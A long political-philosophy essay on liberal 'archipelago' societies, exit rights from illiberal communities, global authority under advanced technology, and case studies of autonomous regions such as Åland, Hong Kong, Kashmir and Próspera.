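In *The liberal archipelago*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2003) argues that freedom of association is the fundamental principle of a free society. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that in the title's metaphor, a liberal society is the sea and associations are the islands in it. People may found new islands and move between them. Each association, which need not be liberal, makes its own rules and enforces them on its members, and those who object can leave.

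Kukathas wants competing and overlapping jurisdictions instead of a hierarchy of authorities, so he gives the central authority very little to do beyond keeping the peace and letting people move. *The Inviolable Conscience* (Mises Review, 2005) notes that he sympathises with some forms of anarchism but does not reject every role for the state.

In a later paper, *Two constructions of libertarianism* (2009), Kukathas describes the drawbacks of giving the common authority so little power. In what he calls the Union of Liberty, a common authority holds every community to strict standards of voluntariness, partly for the sake of children born into these communities. That authority could become powerful and show little respect for moral traditions it disagreed with. In the Federation of Liberty, nobody enforces such standards, so it might contain no community that valued liberty, and even slavery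 might be lawful. Kukathas sees no third possibility and cautiously prefers the Federation. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share his aim of protecting freedom of conscience but argue that his theory does not protect it adequately.

His preference for the Federation is easier to defend when there are other countries nearby. Under a world authority, a Federation might leave local tyrannies unchecked. In a Union, the central government might itself become tyrannical, and people would have no other country to move to.

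The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), imagines a wizard who reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives, campaigners for social justice and believers in unregulated capitalism each found communities. So do some people who want to lose weight, and who ban open boxes of doughnuts. The wizard then unites the communities under a government called UniGov, which has these powers:

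- It commands an army, paid for by the communities, that stops any of them from invading another.
- It stops harms that spread across borders, such as carbon emissions.
- It keeps out media and goods that a community does not want.
- It gives anyone who wants to leave a community free transport, and destroys a city that tries to hold people back.
- It regulates how parents bring up children, and teaches every child a class about the other communities.
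- It collects taxes, with an extra charge for people who benefit from a high-tax community and then move away.
- It governs a capital that admits anyone, and supplies ships to groups who want to found new colonies.

Alexander writes that UniGov does "very very little" apart from its work on children and taxes. It has more functions than that suggests, but some of the additions, such as the open capital, solve real problems. Kukathas (2013) observes in *Exit, freedom and gender* that a person's right to leave a group depends partly on the society she hopes to enter, and in Nozick's framework every community might turn her away.

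Alexander also describes the Archipelago as standing for civilisation against a "barbaric outside world", which helps to explain why its citizens are so loyal to it. New communities settle empty islands. If there were no empty land, a new community would need land that another one held, and UniGov would have to decide which community should give it up.

### Reasons to keep societies different

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill gives a reason to preserve many societies that does not depend on satisfying people's wishes. Past societies were often sure of values that now seem terrible, such as those that justified slavery, and present ones are probably making serious mistakes too. If the whole world permanently adopted one set of values, people might never discover what was wrong with it. He therefore favours a "morally exploratory" world, in which societies try different ways of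 living, people argue freely, and better ideas have a good chance of spreading. He thinks existing countries are already too alike. In 2020, for example, none of them let volunteers catch Covid deliberately to speed up vaccine trials.

Free movement might not be enough to produce such a world. Most people might move to a few rich societies, or an aggressive society might take over the others, and neither result would show that the winners had better values. MacAskill suggested that international rules might limit countries' populations, much as competition law limits companies. He also recognised the paradox that people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent anyone from locking in values. Nozick similarly wrote that the framework should be "fixed as voluntary".

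A centre that protected variety would have to do more than Nozick's minimal state. It might have to stop people from moving to a community willing to admit them, so keeping communities different can conflict with internal exit.

### Dividing the world after advanced AI

Alexander expected oppressive communities to become less oppressive once their workers had left for a nearby factory. If machines did the work, a community might be glad to see people leave, and no other community would gain by taking them in. Clara would need something besides her labour to bargain with. An equal share of natural resources, as Otsuka proposes, would give her that, and so might a share of what the machines produced.

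Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, floated an idea of this second kind on a podcast in 2025. Everyone on Earth would receive an equal share of part of the world's AI capacity, which they could use, sell or pool with others, for example to start a community. But the shares would be worth only as much as the people running the machines chose to deliver, so a community that relied on them would have little independence.

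Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers how groups with different values might bargain over much larger resources, including those of space. Suppose one group places 90% of value on what happens on Earth and 10% on distant star systems, and another group does the reverse. If they split Earth and space equally, each gets 50% of what it wants. If the first group takes Earth and the second takes space, each gets 90%, so both can prefer this bargain without agreeing about values. But threats could spoil such deals, according to the essay. A group might threaten to create something that another group finds horrifying unless the second group makes concessions.

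A division also has to last. In the example, the group with the stars would eventually be far richer than the group on Earth and might take Earth as well. Forethought's nightwatchman machines could prevent this, but they would put both groups under a common authority.

### The authority above the communities

People in these schemes can leave any community but not the authority above them. Bader discusses this objection to Nozick's framework, in which people choose their association but not the "meta-association" it belongs to. He quotes the philosopher Mark Fowler's complaint that, from the communities' point of view, the minimal state is "forcing its ideals on them". For example, people who believe they must convert their neighbours by force may live by their own rules within their community, but the framework stops them from doing what they consider most important.

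People can easily imagine an association with a different central authority, or with none. If the authority forbids them to form it, the whole world is an east-berlin by Nozick's own definition, however many communities it contains. His argument against tyrants also fails when applied to the central authority, because people cannot move to a world that contains everyone except that authority. A defender might reply that the authority has no rivals only because nobody wants to create one, but an authority can honestly say this only if it would let people try.

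Bader partly answers Fowler by arguing that everyone's wishes about their own community can in principle be met together, whereas people want different frameworks and there is only one. Some people will therefore be disappointed whatever happens, but this does not settle which framework to have or who may choose it. Bader also points out that Nozick's argument sets only an upper limit on the state, which leaves open whether people would be better off with less than a minimal state, or with no state.

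Letting people choose among communities therefore does not give the common authority a right to rule. That authority would still need a justification that doesn't depend on people being able to leave, such as Pettit's shared control or Otsuka's appeal to necessity.

### Is a thin authority easier to justify?

Defenders of these schemes can reply that an authority needs less justification if it does less. *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, reports that Nozick later thought a society should use coercion to enforce only an "ethics of respect", which consists of rights against interference. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a post on the blog unifixion, argues that dangers such as nuclear weapons and uncontrolled AI may require a global agency, and that this is a reason to give the agency as few other tasks as possible.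 An agency that also promoted causes its members disliked would lose their cooperation on the task that mattered most.

This reply is good but incomplete. Many people who would resent a world government's views on marriage would accept its ban on invasion, so fewer people would have a serious complaint against a government that only enforced the ban. But a narrow task can require great power. Suppose there are 100 equally strong communities and the centre must be able to stop any 20 of them from attacking the rest. Its forces must be stronger than those 20 combined, so no single community could resist if the centre used those forces for something else.

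Alexander designed the Archipelago to avoid a quarrel he saw in liberal societies over what counts as harm. Most people agree that the law should stop people from harming each other, but if indirect harms count, people can describe almost anything they dislike as harmful. Some would ban gay marriage on the ground that it spreads disease, and others would ban religious schools on the ground that they teach hatred. In the Archipelago, such people can live apart. But when emissions or broadcasts cross a border, UniGov has to decide whether they count as harm, and nobody can leave UniGov if it decides badly. unifixion describes UniGov's mandate as protecting the right to leave, which leaves out most of the powers Alexander gave it.

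### Inspecting every community

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the hardest case for a thin authority. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that somebody would probably use a destructive technology.

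Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. This turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody knew that in advance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

If the hypothesis is true, the centre could not leave each community to police itself. Suppose there are 1,000 communities, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance per century of letting someone build a weapon that kills everyone. The chance that at least one will do so within a century is about 63%. To bring that below 1%, each community would have to reduce its risk to about one in 100,000. A community could hardly prove that it was so reliable, and it would be unwise for the others to trust it without proof.

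How intrusive inspections have to be depends on how hard the weapon is to make. If it takes a large factory, inspectors can visit a few sites and leave everyone else alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which unifixion considers fairly successful because its mandate is narrow, works roughly like this. But while its inspectors were visiting Iraq's declared nuclear sites, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme elsewhere. After the discovery in 1991, the agency needed more power to achieve the same purpose, so it drew up a stronger agreement that gave its inspectors access to undeclared sites.

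North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A central authority guarding against a weapon that could kill everyone could not let a community opt out like that. It would have to use force to inspect any community that refused inspection.

Technological progress can also make dangerous things easier to build. unifixion mentions a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, for a similar agency to monitor limits on AI research. Large data centres are easy to find, but if better methods let people build dangerous systems with less computing power, inspectors would have to search smaller and more private places.

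At the extreme, someone could build the weapon in a kitchen. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" for this case, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He suggests privacy protections, such as blurring people's bodies and hiding their identities until investigators need them, and recognises that a government could abuse the system.

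If inspectors only had to watch factories and laboratories, communities could keep their own laws on marriage, worship, property, schooling and punishment. They would lose control over their defence and over some science and industry, but many small states already have little control over these. If everyone had to wear a tag, a community could still pray and vote as it liked, but it could not keep a ceremony secret or shut out the centre's officers. Its members would have to wear cameras even if, like Alexander's villagers, they wanted to live without televisions.

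The centre might avoid some of this by controlling a scarce ingredient, such as enriched uranium or advanced computer chips, or by preparing defences, such as vaccines. These methods would work only against weapons that needed a scarce ingredient or that a defence could stop. Machines could also do the watching and report only signs of a weapon, which would protect people as long as nobody could change what the machines looked for. But the centre could use the same machines to look for fugitives. A dissident would then be no safer in one community than in another, even if her neighbours were willing to hide her.

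## What makes a right to leave effective

Nozick, Kukathas and Alexander all hold that people may leave their communities. Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) similarly gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their own. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) makes the right to leave binding on the states that have joined the treaty, though they may limit it by law where necessary for purposes such as national security or public health.

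Neither article gives anyone a general right to enter another country. Article 14 of the Declaration comes closest, with a right "to seek and to enjoy" asylum from persecution. An earlier draft included a right to be granted asylum, but the governments negotiating the text removed it. The Refugee Convention of 1951 forbids states to return refugees to places where their life or freedom would be in danger. Someone who simply wants a different government has no such protection, so her right to leave may be useless.

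### Who has to let people in

Sharp argues that states share responsibility for the people they turn away, because sending migrants home helps to keep them under their rulers. He compares these states to the slave catchers of the American South, who gave masters much of their power by returning people who had fled.

Sharp assigns the duty to states collectively, because a single state could reply that it traps nobody, since the migrant might go somewhere else. At a minimum, states must ensure that everyone has one decent country to move to, and North Korea would not count. He would prefer a system that kept families together and offered several destinations, perhaps by asking migrants and states to rank each other. He thinks that open borders would serve equality best, but that equality may not require them.

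A unified order could guarantee a destination without waiting for two hundred governments to agree, although moving there would only be internal exit. Article 12 of the Covenant already also lets anyone lawfully in a state live anywhere within it. If a world state applied this rule to its whole territory, the right to leave one region would come with a right to enter every other. But then no community could choose its members, and a small religious settlement might soon have a majority of unbelievers.

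A weaker guarantee would let communities turn a person away as long as one of them admitted her. Having many communities helps but does not ensure this. If a hundred communities each had an independent 5% chance of accepting a particular migrant, the chance that all of them would refuse her would be about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). In practice, their decisions would not be independent, and an elderly man with a criminal record might be refused by all hundred for the same reason.

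The common authority could keep one territory open to everyone, like the capital in Alexander's Archipelago. No community would then have to admit anybody, but the territory could become a permanent camp for people nobody wanted. *Farewell to Westphalia* (Hope and Ludlow, 2025) mentions "temporary" Palestinian camps in Lebanon that have operated since 1948.

Alternatively, the authority could divide these people among the communities. Suppose 10,000 of them need homes each year, and the communities have 100 million residents between them. Each community would admit one newcomer a year for every 10,000 residents, so a city of 500,000 would take 50, and a monastery of 200 monks would take one every fifty years. Even one newcomer who rejected its vows could be a serious problem for the monastery. The monastery could pay a city to take its share, but if every rich community did this, the poor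 ones would take in everybody.

Communities could also admit people as residents without making them full members. A city could give a newcomer housing and police protection while its churches still decided whom to baptise. This would not help the monastery, where living there means belonging to it.

Hope and Ludlow discuss this problem for self-governing communities that run on blockchains, which are shared digital records that no single party controls. They suggest that communities organised around a culture could choose their members, while those organised around economic opportunity should be open to all. They admit that the two kinds overlap, since a community built around European culture would almost inevitably be wealthy and powerful too.

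### Being allowed to go and being able to go

Kukathas would let groups make their own rules, even illiberal ones, if their members are free to leave. When he defended this view in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he did not require groups to make leaving easy. In his view, having a lot to lose does not by itself make a person unfree to leave. For example, a surgeon who would lose a large salary by resigning is still free to resign.

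The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that this freedom is often least useful to the people who need it most. In some groups, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry young and learn from childhood to defer to men. By the time a woman wants to leave, she may have small children and no income, and she may lose everyone she loves if she goes. Okin also thought that the difficulty of leaving gave the women who stayed less bargaining power.

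The legal philosopher Leslie Green argued in *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1994) that dissenters within a minority group do not lose their rights against the group just because they can leave it. Green noted that people grow up in a religion or culture, unlike a golf club, and that leaving can be frightening and disorienting.

Kukathas is right that people can be free to do something that would hurt them. No authority could make leaving painless, since a woman who gives up her family's faith may lose some of their affection whatever the law provides. But groups create many of the obstacles that Okin describes, such as poor schooling or threats of violence, and an authority could reduce those. Shunning is harder to classify because each member may choose whom to talk to, but a community can organise those choices into a punishment that keeps others from leaving.

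### Leaving without property

The Hutterites are Christians who live in farming colonies and own their property in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), members expelled from a Manitoba colony after they joined another church asked for a share of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada refused, because they had signed articles under which all property belonged to the colony and former members could take none of it. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented, arguing that religious freedom includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a church may not make rules that effectively take this freedom away.

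Even while they belonged to a Hutterite colony, members had no share in its profits, and they could work there for thirty years without owning anything they could sell. In *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), a tax case, the Court of Appeal held that Hutterites owed tax on the living expenses they received but not on a share of their colony's profits.

Fair procedure gives members some protection. In *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a colony whose lawyers had ordered expelled members to leave before a higher church court was due to meet. The Court ruled for the members because the colony had not given them proper notice. It did not overturn the property rule, stated by a judge at an earlier stage of the case, that people who validly lose their membership also lose the right to live in the colony (extract published by the legal research company Alexi).

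The majority in *Hofer v. Hofer* had a good reason to worry about dividing the property. Suppose a colony of 100 people owns land and machinery worth $10 million. If 40 people left with equal shares, the colony would owe them $4 million and might have to sell much of its farm. But people who leave need enough to start again, which may be far less than an equal share. Giving each of the 40 $20,000 instead would cost $800,000. That would be fairly small compensation for decades of work, but it would give them a chance to leave without ending communal life for everyone else.

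The form of payment also matters. Hope and Ludlow point out that a community might pay its members in a currency that is worthless elsewhere. Members who left could then take all their savings with them and still be destitute.

### Schooling and knowledge of other lives

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned three Amish fathers who kept their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, out of school after the eighth grade. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen, and a county court fined each father $5. The Amish believe salvation requires a life apart from worldly influence. They accepted basic schooling, but thought high school taught competition and worldly success at an age when their children should be learning farm work and preparing for baptism.

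The fathers' lawyer had suggested a compromise that Pennsylvania already used, in which Amish teenagers spent three hours a week at an Amish vocational school and otherwise worked at home. Wisconsin's school superintendent rejected it as inadequate. At the trial, an expert on Amish society testified that compulsory high school would ultimately destroy the Amish community as it then existed.

The Supreme Court sided with the fathers, finding that missing one or two years of school would not stop the children from supporting themselves or being good citizens. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but noted that some Amish children might want to become ballet dancers or computer programmers. He thought the state could legitimately prepare children for lives they might choose later. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, objecting that only one of the three children had testified about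 her own views. *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)* (Foster, 2009) describes Douglas as defending the neglected interests of children and reports that three colleagues explicitly disagreed with him.

Amish people choose baptism in late adolescence, so they have a clearer moment of decision than most citizens have about their state. But they decide after their schooling has ended. Two missing years of school may matter little to someone who can find work as a carpenter, but much more where most jobs require advanced training. A court that wanted to protect exit would therefore have to consider the places children might move to, as well as where they grew up.

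Hope and Ludlow argue that even adults cannot sign away their access to knowledge of other communities. A person can hardly choose to leave if she does not know how people live elsewhere, so giving up that access would in effect mean giving up her right to leave, which they think nobody can do. They apply this even to someone who agrees to be a slave. She would have to keep access to basic education and information about other places, and perhaps a deposit large enough to start again.

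They would still let a community describe the outside world as depraved, or filter what its members see, as long as members could switch the filter off. They point out that groups such as the Quakers and Hasidic Jews have survived while surrounded by people with very different customs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it leaves out the groups that dissolved under outside influence.

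The argument also depends on the premise that people cannot give up the right to leave. Hope and Ludlow argue that otherwise people could become prisoners of their past decisions. But they admit it is hard to know what to do about an adult who deliberately makes herself unable to consider alternatives. Children are an easier case, since they have not agreed to remain ignorant.

Hope and Ludlow do not want a central authority to enforce these duties. Instead, other communities would form temporary alliances and cut an offending community off from their networks. Cutting it off could hurt the people it was supposed to help, since they would lose their outside contacts and news. A common authority could send an officer to help one resident leave, although it could also use that officer to spy on the community.

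### One resident of a closed zone

Suppose Ruth is nineteen and lives in a protected zone of 3,000 people who farm in common. The zone's charter says that anyone may leave, but the zone blocks outside news and her schooling ended at thirteen. To use this right, she would need information, schooling, portable resources, safe passage, a place that must admit her and a way to return. Lacking any one of these could keep her there. For example, a bus ticket would be little use if every town turned her away.

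Someone considering leaving first has to find out what life is like outside without her neighbours learning that she asked. The common authority could keep an office in the zone where anyone could read, make calls and get advice in private. The elders could still preach against the outside world, but they would have to tolerate an office they did not control.

Better schooling would have had to begin long before Ruth thought of leaving. If the authority required every child to learn a widely spoken language and study until sixteen, that would change the upbringing of children who never wanted to leave. This is probably the greatest intrusion on the zone's autonomy. The authority could instead pay for Ruth's education after she left. That would interfere less with the zone, but her education might take several years.

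Ruth also needs money that strangers will accept. The zone could pay into a fund that gives everyone who leaves a year's living expenses. It would lose some of its income but keep its common property. If the zone refused, the authority could pay the grant itself and leave the zone's finances alone.

Safe passage would be simple if nobody tried to stop a woman from leaving the zone. If her father locked her in, outside officers would have to enter and bring her out, so the zone would lose exclusive control of its policing. If she had a two-year-old son whose father wanted him to stay, an outside court might have to decide where the boy lived, and the zone would then also lose its final say over some of its family law.

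A city would have to admit her even if it didn't need another farm worker. That burden would fall mainly on the city, but Ruth's zone would probably owe the same duty to people leaving other places, and might have to accept a few outsiders or pay another community to take them.

After six months, Ruth might be lonely and want to go home. Sharp favours a right to return because people lose less by leaving if they can keep their ties to family and culture. This right would also let Ruth try life in the city before deciding whether to stay. But her zone would have to take back someone who could tell her friends what she had seen, and it could no longer threaten people who leave with permanent exile. A right to visit would burden the zone less, but it would not give Ruth a home there if life in the city went badly. The zone might accept a right to return within two years, after which it could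 decide whether to readmit her.

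## Autonomous regions and chartered zones

Ruth's zone would be safe only as long as the common authority kept its promise not to override the zone's government. States have made similar promises to autonomous regions, which run many of their own affairs inside a larger country, and more recently to privately managed zones with their own laws. Some of these promises have lasted a century, while others failed within ten years.

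### Åland

Åland is a group of Swedish-speaking islands between Finland and Sweden, with about 30,000 people. When Finland became independent in 1917, most islanders wanted to join Sweden. Finland offered them self-government instead, and the dispute went to the Council of the League of Nations. The Council's decision of June 1921, quoted in *International guarantees for territorial autonomies* (Spiliopoulou Åkermark, 2025), let Finland keep the islands but required it to protect Swedish in the schools, help islanders keep their land, limit newcomers' voting rights and appoint a governor the islanders trusted.

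Finland and Sweden then agreed that Åland's parliament could complain to the League Council, which would consult an international court on legal questions. Complaints had to go through the Finnish government, which would add its own comments. Finland's envoy, Carl Enckell, had opposed giving the islanders a right to go to the Council or the court. He argued that Finland already needed their consent to amend, interpret or repeal the autonomy law. The islanders never used the procedure, and the League dissolved in 1946. The United Nations did not take over its role, so Spiliopoulou Åkermark calls the guarantees "frozen".

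The islanders' consent is still necessary. Under the current Autonomy Act, which the Finnish legal database Finlex publishes in English, both parliaments must agree to any change to the act. Finland's must follow the procedure for amending the constitution, and Åland's must approve by two-thirds of the votes cast. If Finland signs a treaty that conflicts with the act, the conflicting part takes effect in Åland only if Åland's parliament approves it by the same two-thirds majority. Finland's president must also agree on the governor with the speaker of Åland's parliament or choose from five candidates whom that parliament nominates.

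Åland has therefore kept its autonomy for eighty years without a working international guarantee. The online survey World Autonomies reports that 87% of its people still had Swedish as their first language in 2017. But a government can neglect an autonomy law without amending it. Finnish authorities failed to provide medical guidelines in Swedish even after an ombudsman agreed that the law required them. Representatives of Åland have asked for a new international right of appeal, and a working group report from Finland's Ministry of Justice, *Reform of the Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (2026), proposes giving the islands more power over international obligations.

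### Hong Kong

In the Joint Declaration it signed with Britain in 1984, China promised that Hong Kong would keep its own laws, courts, currency and freedoms for fifty years after the 1997 handover, while Beijing handled defence and foreign affairs. The two governments gave no court or arbitrator the power to settle disputes about the treaty.

China's National People's Congress wrote these promises into the Basic Law, which it adopted in 1990. Only the Congress can amend that law, and Hong Kong's legislature, unlike Åland's, has no veto over amendments. China promised not to make amendments that contradicted its basic policies towards Hong Kong, but it kept the power to decide whether an amendment did so. The Congress's Standing Committee has the final say on what the law means and can apply certain national laws to Hong Kong by adding them to an annex.

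The Basic Law also required Hong Kong to pass its own laws against treason, secession and subversion. The city's government dropped such a bill in 2003 after about half a million people marched against it. In 2019, huge protests broke out over a plan to allow extradition to mainland China. On 30 June 2020, the Standing Committee passed a national security law for Hong Kong and added it to the annex, without a vote in the city's legislature. The law sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, and it overrides conflicting local laws. In February 2021, Hong Kong's highest court held that it could not strike the law down for violating the Basic Law. The next month, Beijing cut the share of directly elected legislators from half to less than a quarter.

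China says that national security was always its responsibility and that it has kept its promises. Britain says that China has broken the treaty, but it had no court to take the case to. Instead, since January 2021, Britain has let Hong Kong residents with British National (Overseas) status move there with their families. More than 150,000 people had done so by 2025.

### Jammu and Kashmir

In 1947, the ruler of Jammu and Kashmir brought the state into India but gave India control only over defence, foreign affairs and communications. Article 370 of India's constitution preserved much of this arrangement. The president needed the state government's agreement to apply other parts of the constitution, and could end Article 370 only if the state's Constituent Assembly, which was writing a constitution for the state, recommended it. The assembly dissolved in 1957 without recommending this. Many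 people concluded that Article 370 had become permanent, since the only body that could agree to end it no longer existed.

Jammu and Kashmir's autonomy had shrunk long before India abolished it. From 1954 onward, successive presidents extended most of the Indian constitution to the state with the agreement of its governments, some of which owed their position to the central government.

In August 2019, Jammu and Kashmir had no elected government, because India's central government had been ruling the state directly since the previous year. The president therefore obtained the "state government's" agreement from a governor whom the central government had appointed. He then ordered that "Constituent Assembly" should mean the state's ordinary legislature, whose powers India's parliament was exercising at the time. The president ended the state's special status on parliament's recommendation.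 Parliament also divided the state into two territories under closer central control. The authorities detained thousands of people and cut off telephones and the internet.

Five Supreme Court judges unanimously upheld the change in December 2023. They held that Article 370 was temporary and that the president could end it alone, now that there was no Constituent Assembly. They found that redefining the assembly had been unlawful, but that this made no difference because the president had not needed its recommendation. They ordered elections, which took place in 2024, and told the government to restore statehood as soon as possible, but set no deadline.

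The judges treated the veto as having lapsed when the body that held it ceased to exist. Their reading is defensible, but it means a region can lose its protection by failing to preserve one institution. A charter for a protected zone would need to specify what happens if the body whose consent is required no longer exists.

### Zones in Honduras

Honduras tried to create a more radical kind of autonomy. In 2013, after its Supreme Court struck down an earlier plan, Congress amended the constitution and passed a law allowing zones with their own taxes, regulations and courts. An American company used the law to set up Próspera, a small chartered city on the Caribbean island of Roatán. Its investors say Honduras promised them fifty years of legal stability.

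A newly elected Congress repealed the law in April 2022, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. The investors had already filed a claim with the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that handles arbitration between foreign investors and states. They originally sought about $11 billion, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Honduras threatens withdrawal from investment dispute tribunal over $11 billion claim* (2023).

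Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but leaving did not cancel a case that had already begun. Honduras also argued that the investors should have gone through its own courts first. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2025, partly because Honduras had never mentioned such a requirement to ICSID, as Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* explains. By January 2026, the investors had reduced their claim to $1.63 billion. *Island City Investors Want Honduras To ‘See Reason’ Or Pay $1.63 Billion* (Mealey's, 2026) quotes them as saying that they "would much prefer a constructive dialogue".

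Honduras next asked the tribunal to rule on its own jurisdiction before hearing the rest of the case. The tribunal refused in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), issued in March, finding that jurisdiction was too closely connected to the rest of the case. Meanwhile, a new president, Nasry Asfura, took Honduras back into ICSID to attract investment. Its membership took effect on 16 August, according to Mason's *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (2026). IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that Indigenous and human rights groups opposed the return.

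Asfura's government has not revived the zones. In September, Cruz (2026) described them as "legally void" in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*. Yet Próspera was still expanding on Roatán in June, according to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026). So in late 2026 the city still exists but has no valid charter in Honduran law, and the claim for compensation is pending.

If the investors win, Honduras will owe them money but will not have to restore the zone. The full claim is about $150 per person in the country. That is a heavy cost for a poor state, but a richer one could pay it and still break its promise. People who moved to Próspera without investing in it might get nothing.

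The repeal also had a democratic justification. Before approving the zones in 2013, Congress had removed four of the judges who struck down the earlier plan. Voters who later elected a different Congress could reasonably object that the earlier one had no right to give away control over part of the country for decades. Protecting a zone from later governments also keeps those governments from correcting its founders' mistakes.

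### Lost autonomy and separatist conflict

Governments sometimes withdraw autonomy because they fear separatism, but doing so may provoke it. Siroky and Cuffe (2015), in *Lost Autonomy, Nationalism and Separatism*, compared ethnic groups that had autonomy with those that had lost it and those that had never had it. Earlier studies often grouped the last two together, which may explain their conflicting findings on whether autonomy calms or encourages separatism.

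Siroky and Cuffe's data cover 324 groups in 100 countries at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000. Before any adjustments, groups that had lost autonomy were 75% more likely to have a separatist movement than groups that still had it. In a statistical model that accounted for wealth, type of government, oil, foreign support and how concentrated each group was, the odds of separatism were about 6.7 times as high for groups that had lost autonomy as for groups that had kept it. If a group that kept its autonomy had a 20% chance of separatism, a similar group that lost it would have about a 63% chance.

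Separatism could also be the cause of the lost autonomy. Siroky and Cuffe checked the order of events and compared otherwise similar groups, and the pattern remained, but they acknowledge that they cannot be certain in every case. Their category is also rather broad, since they count Tibet as losing autonomy in 1949 but describe it as an independent nation before China took over.

*Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination* (Germann and Sambanis, 2020) tracks 686 groups from 1946 to 2012. In a given year, a group that had lost autonomy within the previous two years had about a 7% chance of starting a peaceful campaign for self-rule, compared with 0.8% for other groups. Once a campaign existed, its yearly chance of turning violent was about 12% after a recent loss of autonomy and 2% otherwise.

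The result for violence is less certain than that sixfold difference suggests, because it comes from only 14 outbreaks and includes conflicts that had been violent before. For first outbreaks, the increase was only about three percentage points, and it was no longer statistically significant when Germann and Sambanis controlled for fixed differences between countries. Autonomy lost generations ago was associated with an increase in peaceful campaigns but not clearly with an increase in violence. Germann and Sambanis do not claim to have shown that losing autonomy causes war.

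The effect of autonomy on conflict may depend on when a state grants it. Juon and Bochsler (2023), in *The Wrong Place at the Wrong Time?*, observe that earlier research linked autonomy to conflict in some prominent regime changes but found that it reduced conflict on average. The founding of a world government would be a very large regime change.

### Did outside guarantors make the difference?

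These studies measure what happens after regions lose autonomy, but they don't explain why some regions keep it. Perhaps autonomy lasts when someone outside the state is ready to defend it. Four other regions help test this.

Austria and Italy agreed in 1946 that South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking part of Italy, should have autonomy. Italy at first gave most of the powers to a larger region with an Italian-speaking majority. Austria took the dispute to the United Nations in 1960, and South Tyrol gained much fuller autonomy in 1972. The Faroe Islands have had home rule under Danish law since 1948, with no foreign state as guarantor.

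The United Nations arranged for Eritrea to join Ethiopia as an autonomous unit in 1952, but did nothing when Emperor Haile Selassie abolished Eritrea's autonomy ten years later. In 1924, Britain, France, Italy and Japan transferred the Baltic port of Memel to Lithuania on condition that it be autonomous. Lithuania created a special court to interpret the arrangement. Spiliopoulou Åkermark quotes the scholar Thorsten Kalijarvi's complaint that this made Lithuania "both judge and party". Germany seized Memel in 1939.

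| Region | Outside guarantor | Elected government | Population | Strategic value | Autonomy lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Åland | League, until 1946 | Yes | 30,000 | High, but demilitarised | Yes |
| South Tyrol | Austria | Yes | 530,000 | Moderate | Yes |
| Faroe Islands | None | Yes | 55,000 | Moderate | Yes |
| Hong Kong | Britain | No | 7.5 million | High | Largely lost |
| Jammu and Kashmir | None | Yes | 12 million | High | No |
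| Honduran zones | Investment tribunal | Yes | Very small | Low | No |
| Eritrea | United Nations, in effect | No | About 1 million | High | No |
| Memel | Four powers | Not after 1926 | About 140,000 | High | No |

South Tyrol is the best evidence that an outside guarantor helps protect autonomy, because Austria's pressure came before a clear improvement. But the Faroes have kept their autonomy without a guarantor, and Hong Kong, Eritrea and Memel lost theirs despite having one. An outside guarantor is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. It may help most when the state is already inclined to keep its word and wants good relations with the guarantor.

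Democracy fits the cases better. All three regions that kept their autonomy belong to democracies, where voters can punish a government for breaking the law and courts can rule against it. But elected politicians also ended autonomy in Kashmir and Honduras. India's governing party had long promised to abolish Article 370, and most of its voters lived outside Kashmir. Democracy offers a region little protection if its autonomy is unpopular in the rest of the country.

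Wealth explains less. Åland and South Tyrol are prosperous, but Hong Kong was also much richer per person than mainland China, and its bargaining position still weakened as China grew. Its economy fell from about 18% of the size of the mainland's in 1997 to less than 3% in 2020. Wealth probably protects a region only while the central government needs it.

Leaving a small region alone costs a state little money. Finland's main grant to Åland, for example, is 0.47% of state revenue, not counting new loans and several taxes. But the Honduran Congress abolished that country's zones even though they were smaller than Åland.

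Low strategic value is a more promising explanation, even for Åland, which lies close to Stockholm and where Russia built a fortress in the nineteenth century. In 1921, ten states agreed in the *Convention respecting the Non-Fortification and Neutralisation of the Aaland Islands* to keep the islands unfortified, which made them less useful to any army and gave Finland less reason to interfere. The outside powers may have helped Åland more by removing a motive for breaking the promise than by offering to hear complaints about it.

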